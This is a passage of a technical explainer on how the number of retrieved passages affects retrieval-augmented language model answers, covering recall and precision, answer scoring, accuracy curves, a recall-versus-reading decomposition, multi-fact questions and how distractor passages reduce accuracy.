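# How the number of retrieved items affects the answers of retrieval-augmented language models

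## What does it mean to give a language model more retrieved items?

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, answers questions with a search engine and a language model. A program searches a collection of text for material related to the question and copies the best matches into the prompt, the text the model reads before it writes. The model then answers using the question and the copied material. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. The facts a trained model stores in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are hard to correct or update, but a collection of documents is easy to replace. Asked about political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, Lewis and colleagues' system named 68% of the 2018 office-holders correctly with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and 4% with a 2016 copy.

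Developers of a retrieval-augmented language model must choose how many search results to copy into the prompt. A single result may lack the fact needed to answer the question, so adding more can help. In experiments since 2020, answers have usually improved over the first few results and then leveled off or, in some systems, gotten worse.

### From a question to an answer

*Lost in the Middle*, a study of long prompts by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), uses the question "who got the first nobel prize in physics" as its worked example. Before anyone asks the question, a program cuts the corpus, the whole collection to be searched, into short passages, which many papers call chunks. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words and put the article's title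 in front of each. An *item* is one unit of retrieved text in the prompt. In this example it is a passage, but in other systems it can be a web page, a code snippet or a record from a user's history.

The *retriever*, the search component, scores each passage by how well it matches the question. An older scoring formula called BM25 uses the words that the question and passage share, giving rare words more weight and correcting for passage length. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in the system of Karpukhin and colleagues). Its score is the dot product of the question's vector and the passage's vector, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The network is trained to produce high scores for questions and the passages that answer them, so it can match a question about the "bad guy"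 in a film to a passage about its "villain", even though BM25 would find no shared word. The program can compute the passage vectors in advance, so it only needs to compute the question's vector when someone asks the question.

The retriever then sorts the passages by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Some systems add a *reranker*, a second model that compares each of these passages with the question more carefully and reorders them. The first *k* passages go into the prompt, so giving the model more retrieved items means increasing *k*.

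For the Nobel question, Liu and colleagues print a prompt with k = 5. It begins with an instruction to answer using only the search results and a warning that some of them may be irrelevant. Five numbered documents follow, titled "Asian Americans in science and technology", "List of Nobel laureates in Physics", "Scientist", "Norwegian Americans" and "Maria Goeppert Mayer". The question comes last. The *reader*, the language model that writes the answer, should reply "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen".

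*Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses five chunks, with GPT-5 as the reader, but puts them in the order of the source document and tells the model to say so when the answer is missing.

Only the list of laureates contains the evidence, so it is the *gold passage*. The other four documents are *distractors*, items in the prompt that do not support the correct answer. Some distractors are more harmful than others. Maria Goeppert Mayer won the physics prize in 1963, so a passage about her shares many words with the question. A distractor that closely resembles relevant evidence is a *hard negative*, and retrievers return many of them because they score passages by similarity to the question.

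### Recall and precision

To see how to measure what a retriever has found, suppose someone asks a slightly harder question, such as when the first winner of the physics prize was born. The reader may now need two gold passages, one that names Röntgen and one that gives his birth year, 1845. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages, with the gold ones at ranks 1 and 4.

*RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) defines *recall@k* as the fraction of all gold passages that are among the first k retrieved. *Precision@k* is the fraction of the first k passages that are relevant.

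| k | Gold passages in the first k | Recall@k | Precision@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/10 = 0.2 |

At k = 1, the one retrieved item is evidence, but it does not contain the birth year. At k = 5, the prompt contains everything the model needs. Raising k to 10 adds five distractors and no evidence.

Recall cannot fall as k grows, because the longer list contains the shorter one. Precision can rise from one k to the next (here it goes from 1/3 at k = 3 to 1/2 at k = 4), but it must drop over a long enough list because each question has only a limited number of relevant passages, as *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) explains.

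Some studies measure recall differently. Karpukhin and colleagues report top-k accuracy, the fraction of questions for which at least one of the k passages contains the answer. Muthyam (2026), *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses a related measure, Hit@k, which counts a success when any retrieved chunk comes from the paragraph that the question was written about. Muthyam does not count a matching answer string alone as a success, since short answers such as "South" or "5,000" appear in many unrelated chunks. For questions that need several passages, any measure that requires only one gold passage overstates how well retrieval works. In the table above, such a measure would record a full success at k = 1, although half the evidence is missing.

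### Items, tokens and the size of the corpus

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Discussions of "more context" tend to confuse four numbers that describe a retrieval set-up: the number of items, the number of tokens in each item, the *context length* (the total number of tokens in the prompt) and the size of the corpus.

The context length, excluding the instruction and the question, is the number of items times the tokens per item. Ten passages of 100 tokens and two passages of 500 tokens both fill 1,000 tokens. The ten short passages can come from ten places in the corpus, which gives ten chances of finding the evidence, while the two long ones keep more of the text around whatever they find. An experiment that raises k at a fixed passage size increases both the number of items and the context length, so it cannot show which of them caused a change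 in the answers.

The value of k alone is therefore a poor measure of how much text a model had to read. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) uses k = 5 with chunks of 1,200 tokens, for up to 6,000 retrieved tokens. Muthyam also uses values of k up to 5, but with chunks of 80 to 140 tokens, and the prompts average 470 tokens. OpenAI lists defaults of 800 tokens per chunk and at most 20 chunks for its file-search tool, for a total of up to 16,000 tokens, though neighbouring chunks overlap by 400 tokens, so some of that text may be repeated.

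Multiplying the number of items by their length gives only an approximate prompt length. In the study by Liu and colleagues, each document is a passage of at most 100 tokens, but prompts with 10, 20 and 30 documents average 1,476, 2,946 and 4,419 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo, or about 147 tokens per added document. Titles and document numbers account for some of the difference. Models also split text into tokens differently, so the same ten-document prompts average 1,750 tokens for LongChat-13B, another model in the study.

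The k set in a configuration file may also differ from the number of items that reach the prompt. Muthyam capped the retrieved text at roughly 452 tokens. Going from two chunks to three lengthened the average prompt by 99 tokens, but going from four to five added only 45, which suggests that the cap was cutting off some of the retrieved text.

Corpus size is independent of the number of items retrieved. A system can search 21 million passages or the 20,958 paragraphs in Muthyam's corpus and pass on five items in either case. *BM25 Wins at Scale* keeps the retrieval depth at five chunks while the corpus grows. A larger corpus is more likely to contain the evidence, but it also contains more near misses that can take up the same k places. Li, Stenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat chunk size and corpus size as separate questions.

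### Scoring the answer

Claims that more items help or hurt depend on how someone scored the answers. For short factual questions the traditional scores are exact match and F1, in the form that *SQuAD* (2016), a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, made standard. Both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

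F1 = 2 × (shared tokens) / (tokens in the answer + tokens in the reference)

If there are several reference answers, the best score counts.

If the reference answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each word counts as one token, the answer "Wilhelm Röntgen" gets an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. "The first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen in 1901" is correct and more informative, but it has twelve words, not counting "The", so its F1 is only 2 × 3 / (12 + 3) = 0.4. "Wilhelm Wien", who is a different physicist and won ten years later, also gets 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting an answer as correct if it contains any reference answer.

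Many recent studies instead use a model judge, a second language model that compares the answer with the reference and returns a verdict. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had people label 1,288 model answers as correct or incorrect and checked how well automatic scores agreed with those labels. The average correlation with the human labels was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best of three judges. The gap may be smaller for systems that reply in a bare phrase, because the models in that test reasoned step by step before answering, a style that word matching handles badly. Some judges give grades, such as the one in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which awards 0, 2 or 4 points for no, partial or exact agreement, divides by 4, and averages two such ratings.

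If raising k lengthens the prompt and makes the reader's answers wordier, F1 falls even when every answer stays correct, but a model judge's scores probably wouldn't change.

Personalisation tasks need another kind of score. In one task from *LaMP* (2023), a collection of tests for personalised language models, the model predicts how many stars, from 1 to 5, a particular user gave a product. The retrieved items come from the *user profile*, a record of the user's past texts, ratings or choices that is often too long to fit into a prompt. The usual scores are the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error. The first is the average distance between the predicted and true ratings. The second is the square root of the average squared distance, which gives large misses more weight. Four predictions that miss by 0, 0, 1 and 2 stars have a mean absolute error of 0.75 and a root mean squared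 error of about 1.12. Lower is better for both, so a falling line on a graph shows improvement.

The standard score for generated code is whether it passes its tests. Papers often report this as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts at writing the program, not the number of retrieved items.

### Three shapes of curve

Researchers who study the effect of k usually hold the task, retriever and reader fixed, run the system at several values of k and plot answer quality. The *best k* is the value with the highest measured quality for that combination. The plots have three broad shapes.

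In a steady rise, answers improve with every increase in k. *ParallelSearch* (2025) reports that exact match keeps rising from k = 1 to k = 10 on two sets of questions that require several facts, with the largest gain between k = 1 and k = 3. *AuthTrace* (2026) finds that answers still improve from k = 5 to k = 15, while the share of supporting passages in the prompt falls.

In a plateau, the score stays flat as k increases, or rises briefly and then levels off. In *According to Me* (2026), a test of questions about a person's stored memories, the score barely changes between k = 2 and k = 20.

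In the remaining pattern, answer quality rises and then falls as the number of items grows, so extra items can make answers worse. F1 in *DeepEra* (2026), a system for scientific questions, is highest at k = 5 and drops beyond 10. In Muthyam's experiment, F1 rises from 0.51 at k = 2 to 0.54 at k = 3, then falls to 0.43 at k = 5, even though Hit@k improves at every step.

These labels depend on the experiment at least as much as on the system. Performance that rises steadily up to k = 10 could still peak at 20, but an experiment that stopped at 10 would miss it. *DeepEra* would have reported a steady rise had it stopped at 5. The result also depends on which language model reads the passages. With the same retriever and questions from Wikipedia, Hsia and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 improved up to 10 or more passages and then held level, while Llama models peaked below 5 and declined.

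The choice of score can also change how answer quality appears to vary with the number of retrieved items. In *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026), faithfulness, the degree to which the retrieved text supports the answer, falls after k = 10. The relevance score stays roughly flat over the same runs because it measures only how similar the answer is to the question, and an invented answer can be very similar. Scores can also fall because a model starts returning blank answers, which is how *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) explains a sharp drop after k = 10 on two of its datasets.

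Two of the shapes were already present in the 2020 work of Lewis and colleagues. One version of their system, which modeled the whole answer as coming from a single passage, kept improving as k grew. Another, which could draw on a different passage for each word, performed best at k = 10. Both versions ran the reader on each passage separately, together with the question, and combined the resulting probabilities, weighted by the retriever's scores. Increasing k added more readings without making any of them longer, so prompt length cannot explain the decline after k = 10.

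## Why do extra items help at first, and why do the gains shrink?

A reader without the fact it needs can only guess or answer from what it learned in training. Each extra item is another chance to supply that fact. But the retriever sorts passages by score, so if the scores are useful, the passage at rank 1 is much more likely to contain the evidence than the passage at rank 50. By rank 50, most of the questions that the retriever can help with already have their evidence. For a question with a single gold passage, a random ordering of the corpus would add the same tiny amount of expected recall with every item, while a good ranking puts most of the recall near the front of the list and leaves little for later items.

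In *UnitedQA*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2021) measured how often retrieved passages contained the answer to questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Using the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, they found that at least one of the first 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of the questions, rising to 85.4% with 100 passages. On average, each of the first 20 passages added 3.9 percentage points and each of the next 80 added 0.09.

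### Early systems that read many passages

Higher recall improves answers only if the reader can use what the retriever finds. Many readers in 2020 were extractive, meaning they copied a span of text from a passage instead of writing an answer. Most of these seemed to do best with 10 to 20 passages, according to *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020).

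Fusion-in-Decoder kept improving up to 100 passages. Going from 10 passages to 100 improved exact match by 3.5% on Natural Questions and by 6% on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The system's encoder, the half of the network that processes the input, turns each passage into vectors together with the question but separately from the other passages. Its decoder, the half that writes the answer, then uses the vectors of all the passages at once. Because the encoder never compares passages with each other, its computing time grows in proportion to the number of passages rather than the square of that number.

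That gain depended on how Izacard and Grave trained the reader. They gave every model 100 passages at test time, but a model trained on 5 passages per question scored 37.8 on Natural Questions and one trained on 100 scored 46.5. Another 1,000 training steps with 100 passages raised the five-passage model's score to 45.0. So an apparent limit on how many items a reader can use may partly reflect too little training on long lists.

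*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a system that uses retrieval to continue a text. RETRO splits the text into chunks of 64 tokens and finds each chunk's nearest neighbours, the most similar chunks in a very large database. A separate encoder reads these neighbours along with the 64 tokens that followed each one in its source. Predictions of web text improved with up to 40 neighbours and then began to get worse. Borgeaud and colleagues suggested that the lower quality of the later neighbours might be the cause.

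Most current systems put all the retrieved items into one long prompt. Neither of these systems does, so their figures of 100 and 40 are poor guides to how many passages a chat model can handle.

Even a reader that keeps improving may gain less than the retriever does. When Cheng and colleagues increased the number of passages from 20 to 100, recall on Natural Questions rose by 7.0 points, but exact match rose by only 2.0 points for their extractive reader and 3.0 for a generative reader modelled on Fusion-in-Decoder. On TriviaQA, recall rose by 4.5 points and exact match by 1.8 and 3.2, respectively. Cheng and colleagues thought noise from the additional passages was the likely cause, but exact match would have risen less than recall even without noise, because no reader answers every question for which it has the evidence.

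### Separating recall from reading

A little bookkeeping separates the two effects. For a given k, divide the questions into those whose prompt contains the needed evidence and those whose prompt does not. Let R(k) be the share of questions with the evidence, g(k) the reader's accuracy on them, and b(k) its accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is then

A(k) = R(k)g(k) + (1 − R(k))b(k)

This equation is true by definition because it is an average over two groups, so it holds however the reader works. For questions that need one gold passage, R(k) equals average recall@k. For questions that need several, R(k) counts only those with all of their evidence in the prompt.

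Now raise the number of items from k to k′, and write R, g and b for the old values and R′, g′ and b′ for the new ones. The change in accuracy is

A′ − A = R′g′ + (1 − R′)b′ − Rg − (1 − R)b

Next, add and subtract Rg′ + (1 − R)b′, which is the accuracy that the new g′ and b′ would produce with the old recall. Regrouping gives

A′ − A = (R′ − R)(g′ − b′) + R(g′ − g) + (1 − R)(b′ − b)

The gain from new evidence is (R′ − R)(g′ − b′), the share of questions that acquire their evidence multiplied by how much having it improves accuracy. R(g′ − g) is the effect of any change in accuracy with evidence, and (1 − R)(b′ − b) is the effect of any change in accuracy without it. These last two terms are usually negative if the added items distract the reader.

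The numbers below are invented, but they show how an ordinary retriever and an ordinary reader can produce a peak.

| k | R | g | b | Accuracy A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | .90 | .20 | .550 |
| 5 | .70 | .88 | .18 | .670 |
| 10 | .80 | .85 | .17 | .714 |
| 20 | .88 | .80 | .15 | .722 |
| 40 | .90 | .74 | .14 | .680 |

Recall rises with each row of the table, while g and b fall. Accuracy peaks at k = 20, and splitting each step into its parts shows why.

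| Step | Gain from new evidence | Effect of lower g | Effect of lower b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | +.140 | −.010 | −.010 | +.120 |
| 5 to 10 | +.068 | −.021 | −.003 | +.044 |
| 10 to 20 | +.052 | −.040 | −.004 | +.008 |
| 20 to 40 | +.012 | −.053 | −.001 | −.042 |

The gain from new evidence shrinks at each step because fewer questions still lack their evidence. The loss from lower g grows, partly because g drops faster and partly because a larger R multiplies the drop. A one-point fall in g lowers accuracy by half a point when half the questions have their evidence, and by nearly a full point when 88% do. In this example, recall at k = 40 would have to be .97 instead of .90 for accuracy to match k = 20.

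The peak moves if the retriever or the reader changes. For example, a better retriever could achieve R = .75, .88, .90, .91 and .92 at the same five values of k, with the same g and b. Alternatively, a steadier reader could have g = .90, .89, .88, .86 and .85, with the original retriever and the same b.

| k | Original system | Better retriever | Steadier reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .550 | .725 | .550 |
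| 5 | .670 | **.796** | .677 |
| 10 | .714 | .782 | .738 |
| 20 | **.722** | .742 | .775 |
| 40 | .680 | .692 | **.779** |

The better retriever raises accuracy at every k and lowers the best k from 20 to 5, since it finds most of the evidence early and later items add little. With the steadier reader, the best k is at least 40, the largest value in the table. A developer who upgrades either component and keeps the old k may lose some of the benefit.

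The identity also applies to the extractive reader of Cheng and colleagues, which can only copy text from the passages. Its accuracy when no passage contains the answer, b, should therefore be close to zero. Dividing exact match by recall then gives g, which was .635 with 20 passages and .607 with 100. By the formula, new evidence added about 4.2 points of accuracy on Natural Questions and the lower g removed about 2.2, leaving the 2.0-point gain they measured.

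The set of questions used to calculate g changes as k grows, so we can't tell from these figures whether the extra passages confused the reader. Going from 20 passages to 100 added another 7% of the questions to the set, and these may be harder. A passage ranked below 20 may express the evidence in an unusual way, or contain the answer string by chance without answering the question. The totals would be the same if the reader had kept every correct answer it gave with 20 passages and got 29% of the newly covered questions right. To find out whether extra items do any harm, researchers have to keep the evidence in place and change only the rest of the prompt.

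### Questions that need several facts

Extra items keep improving recall for longer when a question needs several facts. If a retriever finds each needed fact with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it finds complete evidence for 80% of one-fact questions, 64% of two-fact questions and 41% of four-fact questions.

Suppose the original R values in the invented example apply to each fact separately. For two-fact questions, the chance of having both facts is then .25, .49, .64, .77 and .81. With the same g and b as before, going from k = 10 to k = 20 raises accuracy by .048, compared with .008 for one-fact questions. Going from k = 20 to k = 40 still lowers accuracy, but by .027 instead of .042.

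Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured the size of this effect with a real retriever. They used MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about 609 news articles. Each answerable question needs two to four facts from different articles. They cut the articles into 6,296 overlapping chunks of 256 tokens. For each of the 2,255 answerable questions, they ranked the chunks with an OpenAI embedding model and checked where the annotated facts appeared in the ranking.

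| k | Questions with at least one needed fact | Questions with all needed facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

At k = 10, the retriever does well at finding at least one of the facts a question needs, but poorly at finding all of them. For inference questions, one of the benchmark's three types of answerable question, it finds all the facts only 8% of the time. The share of questions with at least one fact also levels off earlier. From k = 10 to k = 50, it rises by 16 points, while the share with all the facts rises by 38. A developer who tracked only whether the retriever found at least one fact would probably stop adding chunks much too early.

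Banerjee and colleagues then tested three readers on 50 of the questions, with k from 4 to 200. The table shows the share of correct answers when they prompted the readers for only an answer.

| k | Questions with all needed facts | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 58% | 24% | 38% |
| 10 | 28% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
| 25 | 44% | 70% | 38% | 50% |
| 50 | 58% | 72% | 56% | 58% |
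| 100 | 64% | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| 200 | 90% | 78% | 68% | 70% |

All three models did best at k = 200, where the chunks alone total about 51,000 tokens. If g fell over this range, the extra evidence more than made up for it.

The sample had only 50 questions, so each one changes accuracy by two percentage points, and an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Sonnet's rise from 24% to 68% is far too large to be chance, but the differences between neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance. The sample was also somewhat easier than the full set, with complete evidence for 28% of questions at k = 10, compared with 19% in the full set. A follow-up tested three models with downloadable weights on 200 questions, at k = 10 and k = 200 only. Accuracy rose from 47.5% to 67.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, from 53% to 72.5% for GLM-5.2, and from 43.5% to 51% for a smaller Nemotron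 model.

GPT-5 gained the least of the three readers in the main test, possibly because it already answered many questions correctly without complete evidence. At k = 4, only 14% of the questions had complete evidence, yet GPT-5 answered 58% correctly. Even if it got every fully covered question right, it must have answered at least 51% of the others correctly. The same calculation gives a minimum of 12% for Sonnet and 28% for Gemini. Correct answers without complete evidence may have come from partial evidence, training, lucky guesses or passages that the annotators had not marked. Whatever their source, they raise b in the identity, so the reader has less to gain when extra items supply the missing facts.

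In a second version of the test, the models also had to list the lines that supported their answers. Answer accuracy still rose overall between k = 4 and k = 200, but the share of responses with both a correct answer and complete citations was highest at k = 4 for every model. It fell from 34% to 22% for GPT-5, from 26% to 12% for Sonnet and from 26% to 20% for Gemini.

The scoring seems to exaggerate this decline. At k = 4, GPT-5 was credited with citing complete evidence for 34% of the questions, but the retriever had found complete evidence for only 14%. The score apparently left out facts that the retriever missed, which makes small values of k look better than they are.

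Banerjee and colleagues also compared retrieval with a long prompt containing every article that held a needed fact, plus 20 others, averaging about 58,000 tokens. When asked for only an answer, GPT-5 scored 82%, Sonnet 68% and Gemini 80%. These scores are well above those for k = 10, but the retriever had to search all 609 articles, while the long prompt always included the right ones. Banerjee and colleagues stress that the gap therefore combines the difficulty of finding the articles with any difference in how well the models read them. They also used a single embedding model with no reranker, and a stronger search step might find the same facts with far fewer chunks.

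### What formal theory adds

The identity describes how R, g and b combine, but it cannot predict any of them. Several theorists have tried to derive the error of a retrieval system from assumptions about its parts. Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-dependent Retrieval-Augmented Models*, bound the error by a sum of contributions from the retriever, the reader and the limited training data. Their analysis fixes k at 1, so it reveals little about the effect of retrieving more items.

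Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, let the number of retrieved items vary, but in a much simpler setting than real prompts. Each item is a vector paired with a numerical label, which is a linear function of the vector plus random noise. The task is to predict the label of a new vector, the query. The prompt holds m ordinary examples, drawn at random, and n retrieved examples, whose vectors lie close to the query, so n corresponds to k. The reader is a single layer of linear self-attention, a simplified version of the mechanism language models use to combine information across a prompt, and its weights stay fixed after training. All the vectors and noise follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions.

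If every retrieved label is equally noisy and the retrieved vectors are very close to the query, the expected squared error is at most of the order of

σ² + σ²dm/(m + n)² + σ²ᵣd²n/(m + n)² + ‖β‖²[d/m + d²(n/(m + n))²]

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, σ² is the noise in ordinary labels, σ²ᵣ is the noise in retrieved labels, and ‖β‖² measures the strength of the true linear relationship. The standalone σ² term is the noise in the query's own label, which no reader model can remove.

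The two terms that divide the noise by (m + n)² come from random errors in the examples. Once n is large, they shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n or faster, because random errors average out. The term with d²(n/(m + n))² is a systematic error that grows with the share of the prompt made up of retrieved examples. For m = 10, the factor (n/(m + n))² is .03 at n = 2, .25 at n = 10 and .64 at n = 40. This error grows because the layer learned its weights from examples spread over the whole space and cannot adjust to retrieved examples, which all cluster around the query.

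A finite number of retrieved examples therefore minimises the error. Guo and colleagues show that this number hardly depends on m and gets smaller as the retrieved labels get noisier.

They also consider labels that get noisier with distance from the query, which is closer to how a ranked list behaves. If the squared distance grows with rank i as i^q, their bound on the systematic error grows without limit for any q above zero, and their bound on the random error does too once q exceeds 1/2. In that case, adding examples eventually does more harm than good.

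The general trade-off seems plausible for real prompts, but the details match poorly. A passage is not a labelled example, and a wrong passage misleads a reader in ways that random Gaussian noise does not. Users care about whether an answer is correct rather than its squared error. The formula also leaves out constant factors, so nobody can use it to calculate the best k for an actual system.

Guo and colleagues tested two question-answering models, ATLAS and RAVEN, with up to 40 retrieved items on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. When the items were solved questions from the training set, accuracy rose sharply and then fell. When they were Wikipedia passages, it rose slowly and steadily. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the two collections: the training set soon runs out of similar questions, whereas Wikipedia still has relevant passages further down the list. They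 may well be right, but they matched each curve to a type of noise after seeing it, and a theory that allows for both a decline and a levelling-off is hard to refute with two curves. The decline also appeared only with solved questions, which resemble the theory's labelled examples, and not with the passages that most systems retrieve.

A later paper, *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), gives a formula in which a linear attention layer with retrieved documents performs one step of gradient descent, the standard method for fitting a model to data. Layers trained with 2, 5, 10 and 25 documents behaved as the formula predicts. This supports the mathematics of linear layers, but the "documents" in the experiment were numerical features, not text.

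Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, study training a model on the retrieved data instead of placing the data in a prompt. They too assume that items get noisier with rank. The systematic error of the linear attention layer grows as n^(2q), even when the retriever has chosen the right dataset. On the same data, the estimation error of ordinary least squares, the textbook way to fit a line, shrinks in proportion to d/n. The layer does badly because it gives every item equal weight, and in simulations the problem went away once Lad and Hao weighted the items by their reliability. Noisy items far down the list therefore need not make predictions worse if the model can identify the unreliable ones and give them less weight.

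## How do wrong or misleading items lower the quality of answers?

Accuracy can fall as k grows only if g (accuracy with the evidence in the prompt) or b (accuracy without it) falls. Distractors are the likely cause of either drop, and researchers have tested this by comparing different kinds of distractor.

### A rise and a fall on Natural Questions

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, measured how well four readers answered Natural Questions as k grew. The readers were Gemma-7B-Chat, Gemma-2-9B-Chat, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The passages, each under 100 words, came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One set of runs used BM25 and another used e5, a dense retriever. Recall@40, which here measures whether relevant passages are among the first 40, was .90 for e5 and .73 for BM25.

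With e5, every reader's accuracy rose over the first few passages and then either declined sharply or levelled off, whereas with BM25 it generally kept rising or slipped only slightly. The pattern was the same on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, even though e5 found more of the evidence there (recall@40 was .85 for e5 and .57 for BM25).

This could happen even if the two retrievers' distractors were equally harmful. As in the invented example with the better retriever, e5's later passages add little new evidence to offset any damage they do, while BM25's later passages still add new evidence, which can hide the same damage.

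Jin and colleagues also found that the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Chat was lower than recall at every k. They took this as a sign that irrelevant passages were misleading the model, though an imperfect model would score below recall anyway. The e5 lists had higher precision than the BM25 lists, meaning fewer distractors, yet accuracy fell more steeply with the e5 lists, so the number of distractors alone can't explain the difference.

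### One gold passage among distractors

To isolate the effect of distractors, Jin and colleagues built prompts that each contained exactly one gold passage. The distractors came from e5, BM25, another dense retriever called Contriever, or a random draw. For each retriever, they took the highest-ranked passages, skipping the gold passage and any other that contained the answer string. They then shuffled the passages so the gold one had no fixed position. Because every prompt contained the evidence, any change in accuracy was a change in g.

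Accuracy generally fell as the number of distractors grew for all three readers tested. Distractors from e5 lowered accuracy more than those from BM25 or those drawn at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but lost accuracy with hard negatives.

All the passages were short, so prompts with the same number of them had similar lengths. The gap between e5 distractors and random ones must therefore come mostly from the passages' content. This gap also means that long-context tests with random filler, such as the "needle in a haystack" test, overstate how well readers handle real search results.

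One question shows why a better retriever supplies more harmful distractors. It asks between which times the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, and the reference answer is "Till September". The top five distractors from e5 are all about Nigeria or a community there. The first says that this wind reaches the south of the country in February and the north in June, so a model could wrongly give those two months as the answer. BM25 returned passages that share words with the question, including ones on wind direction, the Gulf Stream and the climate of the United Kingdom. The random passages were on subjects such as a Catholic church in Ireland and chess titles. Jin and colleagues classed all five e5 passages, two BM25 passages and none of the random passages as related to the question.

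After the program removes the passages that contain the answer, a good retriever's top-ranked passages are those that come closest to answering the question without actually answering it.

The same example shows a weakness in the test. One of the BM25 passages, about the Oron people of south-eastern Nigeria, mentions that the wet season ends in September and that south-west winds bring heavy rain. Jin and colleagues labelled it unrelated, but it comes close to supporting the reference answer. It passed the filter because it lacks the exact words "Till September". Hidden evidence like this makes distractors look less harmful than they are. Other passages may support a defensible answer that the scoring counts as wrong, which would make distractors look more harmful than they are. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

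### What a distractor changes inside the model

Language models combine information across a prompt through attention. At each layer, the model scores every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Because the total is fixed, putting weight on a distractor leaves less for the evidence.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, plotted these attention weights for the question of who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo. The gold passage stated that Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian, and two distractors were also about Solo and the ship. Llama 2 7B wrongly answered "Han Solo", with a disproportionate share of its attention on one distractor. But the model gave the same wrong answer when the prompt contained only the gold passage, so the plot doesn't show that competition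 for attention caused the error.

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) studied the vectors that a model computes at each layer for the last token of the prompt. The final layer's vector determines the first token of the answer. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 17B and Qwen3-Next-80B on four question sets. They used GPT-5 to label the retrieved documents as relevant or distracting, and used documents retrieved for other questions as random documents.

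In Llama 4, prompts with random documents formed a separate cluster by about layer 23. Prompts with relevant documents and prompts with distracting ones stayed mixed together until about layer 35 and still overlapped at the end. The model seems to detect a document on the wrong subject fairly early but to have trouble telling a nearly relevant document from real evidence.

The accuracy results are consistent with this. Yeh and Li called a question hard for a model if the model couldn't answer it without documents. The table shows the percentage of hard questions from Natural Questions that models answered correctly.

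| Model | One relevant document | With 3 distracting documents added | With 3 random documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1 | 47.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama 4 17B | 64.0 | 47.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 66.7 | 51.2 | 62.8 |

In all twelve such comparisons on hard questions, across three models and four question sets, adding three distracting documents lowered accuracy, by an average of 14 points. Accuracy was also always lower than with three random documents, which lowered it by 2.5 points on average. In one case the random documents raised accuracy by 13 points, which suggests that some of the groups were small or did not contain exactly the same questions.

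Yeh and Li stress how well the models handled the other documents. The final vectors stayed close to those for the relevant document alone, and they suggest that retrieving more documents can be beneficial if at least one is likely to be relevant. With all 20 retrieved documents in the prompt, average accuracy on questions the models could already answer was about the same as with only relevant material. On the hard questions, accuracy fell in ten of twelve cases, and by 9 points on average across all twelve. People need retrieval for the hard questions, so the results seem less reassuring than Yeh and Li suggest.

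### How many confusable items does it take?

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues present the most explicit theory of competition for attention in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (September 2026). They argue that the main danger comes from the highest-scoring distractor, not the average one. Each added distractor raises the chance that at least one will outscore the evidence.

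Their model contains one item with the evidence, whose attention score S is at most γ. There are also N distractors, whose scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the only distractor has score Z, the evidence gets this share of the attention:

1 / (1 + exp((Z − S)/τ))

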